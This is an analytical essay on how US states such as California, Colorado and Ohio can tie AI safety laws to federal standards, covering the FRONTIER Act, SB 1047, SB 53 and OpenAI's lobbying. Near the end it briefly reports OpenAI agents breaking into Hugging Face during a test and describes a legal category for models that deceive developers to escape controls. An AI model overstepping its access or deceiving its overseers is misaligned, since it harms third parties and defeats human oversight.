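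On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in SB 1047. It would also let a cabinet secretary order restrictions on a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, with penalties for defying the order of up to $10 million per violation per day (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The developer could demand a quick hearing where the secretary would have to justify the order.

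As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says the bill aims in part to prevent a patchwork of state rules, an argument that SB 1047's opponents had also used. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists among the sponsors Scott Peters, one of the eight California Democrats who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. At least one of the eight therefore backed a binding federal alternative, almost two years later. The bill went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan listed no further action by 9 September.

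In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Trahan began to rewrite the bill. She proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

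Some defenders of state power accepted part of the case for federal control. The National Governors Association said on 22 November that the federal government should oversee national and international risks, while states should keep authority over uses of AI in areas they already governed, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, also thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks. But he had proposed his own state law on safety protocols and incident reports because Congress had not acted, and he opposed blocking state laws for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI," as quoted by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

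If Congress does not pass H.R. 9925 before 3 January 2027, the bill will expire and Trahan will have to introduce her version as a new bill.

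## Could a state use federal standards without waiting for them?

A state such as California can impose its own duty immediately and specify in the same law how federal standards will affect that duty once they exist. It can write such a provision in at least four ways, which differ in who decides whether a federal standard is good enough and in what happens if the standard never appears.

### A duty to consider federal guidance

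SB 1047 used the lightest link to federal standards, a duty to consider federal guidance. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 had a similar duty, although it dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, not with catastrophic risks. Companies using these systems needed a risk management policy that, according to the National Law Review, had to be reasonable in light of factors such as national and international guidance.

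A duty like this is easy to satisfy on paper, because an outsider will struggle to tell whether a company considered the guidance seriously.

California took a different approach in SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law is lighter than SB 1047, with no general duty of reasonable care and no ban on releasing dangerous models. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards", international standards and industry best practices.

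A developer could answer that it does not use a particular NIST document. But it must comply with its own published commitments, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a developer wrote that it would follow the Institute's draft advice to have outside experts attack its safeguards, and then used only its own staff. That would violate California law, even though the federal guidance is voluntary, because the developer had promised to follow it. The drawback is that this gives developers a reason to promise little, or to make vague promises that are hard to break.

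### A defense for following a named framework

In 2018, Ohio gave businesses an incentive to follow federal cybersecurity guidance. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company sued over a data breach can defend itself by showing that its written security program "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. These frameworks include several NIST documents. The defense applies to tort claims (civil suits over harm) that blame the breach on poor security. Companies don't have to adopt a program, but they can't use the defense without one.

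Under the Ohio law, the proper scale of a company's security program depends on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools, so a dentist does not need the same defenses as a hospital. When NIST publishes a final revision of a listed framework, companies relying on it have a year to conform to the revision.

Proving that a program conforms can be difficult. *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*, a note from the law firm Vorys, points out that many of the frameworks, including NIST's, have no standard certification process. A company could pay for a good program and still have to argue in court over whether it conformed.

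This design would have worked less well for frontier AI in 2024. Ohio could name finished documents on a familiar problem. The federal guidelines closest to SB 1047 were still a draft, and they let each developer choose its own risk threshold. A developer could have chosen a lax threshold, followed every other step, and claimed the defense after a catastrophe. A state could have prevented this by setting a minimum threshold, but then it would have had to answer the question the federal bodies had left open.

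The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) included a stricter defense, available only when the state's Attorney General sued. A company had to prove that it had found and corrected the violation itself, through user feedback, an internal review, or adversarial testing or red-teaming as NIST used those terms. It also had to prove that it complied with the latest version of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or with another framework that the act accepted.

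Colorado's act named the "latest version" of NIST's framework, which avoided tying companies to outdated advice but also let a future federal administration change the terms of a state defense. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, which Colorado was using in a law against discrimination. The act partly reduced this risk by also requiring companies to correct their violations.

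No company ever used the defense. The act's main duties were due to begin in February 2026, but the legislature postponed them to June after negotiations over a revision failed, according to *SB 189* (Rice, 2026), a comparison by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Governor Jared Polis then signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

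The replacement dropped the defenses, the duty of reasonable care and the duty to keep a risk management program, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The bill that Rice analyzed instead gave companies 60 days to fix a violation before the Attorney General could act. Without the broader duty, a defense based on NIST's framework would have served little purpose. CBS News (2026) reported that Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first one "pretty aggressive" and said he was perhaps "a little bit ahead of my time". His remarks concern the whole law, so its repeal is poor evidence that the link to NIST had failed.

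### Accepting a federal rule as equivalent

SB 53 also lets California accept a federal rule in place of its own, but only for reporting serious incidents. State law normally gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

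The federal alternative works in three steps:

- The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. The document must also be meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
- A developer that wants to use it declares this to the Office. California then treats the developer as complying with the state's reporting rules as long as it meets the federal ones.
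- If the developer fails to meet the federal standard, it violates California law. If the federal standard no longer qualifies, the Office must withdraw the designation.

This is the most useful of the four designs for a state that expects federal work to arrive late, because developers report to California until there is an acceptable alternative. The legislature did not have to predict when an alternative would arrive or which agency would provide it.

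The clause can make voluntary guidance binding. For example, the federal incident practices of October 2026 include notifying the government. If the Office judged the reporting part strict enough and designated it, a developer could choose to follow it instead of the state's rules. California could then penalize a large developer for breaking guidance that carries no federal penalty.

The clause allows the Office to designate a federal document but doesn't require it to, so a company could face two sets of paperwork even after a good federal rule exists. A federal rule also doesn't have to require companies to report to California to qualify. From 2027, the Office must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, which could have gaps if developers report only to the federal government.

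Colorado's 2024 act had a broader exemption, covering AI systems that complied with federal standards at least substantially equivalent to the act's own requirements. The company had to show that it qualified, but no state office had to approve the standard first. This is quicker, but it leaves the company unsure whether it qualifies until someone challenges its claim.

Outside incident reporting, SB 53 adapts to federal progress more slowly. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. Its recommendations must align with a federal legal definition where that suits the law's purpose, but only the legislature can adopt them. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticized the law for being hard to update. The group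 wanted a federal law that would let agencies set formal standards for companies and enforce them.

### Ending the state law when Congress acts

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date or when a certain event occurs. SB 1047 could have included one that ended it when a federal law on frontier AI took effect. This would have met much of Lofgren and Eshoo's demand that California defer to Congress, while holding developers to binding safety duties in the meantime.

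SB 53 has no such clause. It provides that the act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", which adds little, because a federal law that preempts a state law displaces it anyway.

Lawmakers have to define the triggering event carefully. A 2013 California law required health insurers to accept every applicant, but if Congress repealed the federal requirement to buy insurance, this rule would lapse 12 months later. In 2017, Congress cut the penalty for being uninsured to zero but left the requirement in the tax code. The requirement had lost most of its force without being repealed, so the triggering event had not clearly happened.

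A clause triggered by any federal AI law would be especially risky. If Congress passed a bill that only funded NIST's research, such as one of the 2024 bills to put the Institute into law, the clause would end California's safety duties without replacing them. A better clause would apply only once federal duties at least as strict as the state's had taken effect. Someone would still have to decide whether the federal duties were strict enough, as the Office does under SB 53.

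California also considered a fixed start date for one duty. In July 2025, proposed amendments to SB 53 would have required outside audits only from 2030. The delay was meant to give what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. It would have given everyone a deadline, which a request to wait until the science is ready does not. The legislature removed the audits before passing the bill, so the enacted law provides no evidence of how well a fixed start date works.

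The designs would respond differently to the two federal problems that California had most reason to fear:

| Design | Example | If the federal work never appears | If a later administration weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to consider | SB 1047; Colorado's 2024 act | The state's other duties continue | Companies have weaker advice to consider, but the state's other duties stay the same |
| Defense | Ohio's cybersecurity law; Colorado's 2024 act | Existing duties continue without the defense | The defense becomes easier to use if the law accepts the latest version |
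| Equivalence | SB 53's incident reporting | Developers report under state rules | The state withdraws its acceptance once the rule no longer qualifies |
| Sunset | California's 2013 health insurance law | The state law continues | The state may have to pass its law again |

A state could adopt any of these designs without waiting for federal standards. Equivalence addresses both problems best because a state office can keep checking the federal rule, but the office needs staff with enough expertise to judge it.

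### What OpenAI asked for after 2024

Much depends on what a state accepts as equivalent to its own requirements, as OpenAI's requests show. On 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a "parallel regulatory framework", such as the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. The EU code is a voluntary document that helps companies show they are following the EU's AI Act.

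OpenAI had announced the week before that it would sign the EU code, and it already had an agreement with CAISI, as the Institute was then called. Under its own proposal, it would probably have met California's requirements without doing anything more.

Lehane argued that this would avoid duplicate and inconsistent rules. He also wrote that CAISI and the EU's system could carry out testing "that a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. He wanted states to encourage developers to work with the bodies best equipped to do such testing.

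He was right about classified testing. Even *The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025), a hostile essay, accepted that California should not test models against classified biological threats. But under SB 53, developers would assess their own models, publish their safety plans and report incidents. California could require that without testing models itself or having classified information.

The essay mainly criticized OpenAI for confusing harmonization with substitution. Harmonization aligns definitions and reduces paperwork while the state keeps its power to enforce the law, whereas substitution replaces one system with the other. The essay also argued that CAISI's agreements, which California could not enforce, were voluntary, tailored to individual companies and focused on national security, and that the public might not be able to see their results.

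This criticism is persuasive because Lehane's test was whether a company had signed an agreement. He did not say what should happen if the company later withdrew or ignored the testers' findings. Under SB 53's equivalence clause, the developer has to meet a standard at least close to California's, and the state can penalize it for failing. Senator Scott Wiener's office described SB 53 as turning developers' voluntary commitments into law so that they would all compete under the same rules, whereas OpenAI's proposal would have let voluntary commitments satisfy the law.

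The legislature did not adopt OpenAI's broader proposal. In his signing statement, quoted in FPF's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom defended California's role in shaping AI policy, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

By July 2026, OpenAI had accepted that states could legislate on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois had all moved to do so, and in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) welcomed their efforts as "reverse federalism". He argued that states could create a national standard in practice, before Congress wrote one, by passing laws that mirrored one another. He listed the shared elements as published safety frameworks with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and the independent audits that Illinois had added.

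In 2024, OpenAI's Kwon had treated state action as a cause of fragmented policy, but Lehane was now proposing coordinated state laws as a way to avoid it. OpenAI's view of testing had not changed, and Lehane wrote in the July article that states should not conduct highly technical reviews or manage significant national security risks. He also warned against "policy creep", meaning states adding their own requirements to the shared core.

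OpenAI went further in August 2026, a month after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company asked California to expand SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

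According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover conduct that could "bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information. A model could break into another company and steal its data without causing an incident as SB 53 defined it. Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

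Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that would struggle to pay for monitoring and safety staff, but that they might also be necessary. The worry about competitors is weaker while SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, since a small start-up is unlikely to be able to afford such training. It would grow if the state lowered that threshold.

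OpenAI's August request weakens the argument that California had to wait for a federal standard before imposing safety duties. OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring during training without waiting for Congress, even though such monitoring is difficult and OpenAI said its own new safeguards had been costly and had delayed research. On 31 August, it also backed a California bill on young people's use of AI, citing "the absence of federal action" (O'Leary, 2026, *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*). That was a smaller change, because OpenAI had never claimed that all AI policy was a federal matter.

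### The other letter writers

CalChamber and a coalition of technology trade groups took a softer line on SB 53 than on SB 1047. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed them as "opposed unless amended", which left room for agreement. They may have become more willing to accept a state law, but SB 53 also demanded much less of developers. Two other industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed SB 53 outright.

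Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 but still said it would prefer federal rules, much as it had in its letter to Newsom about SB 1047. Jack Clark, one of its founders, gave Congress another reason to act early. According to nomadsvagabonds' account of his testimony, he feared that if an accident happened before a federal framework existed, lawmakers would respond with extreme rules that could damage the industry. On that view, waiting could produce a worse law than acting before the science was ready.
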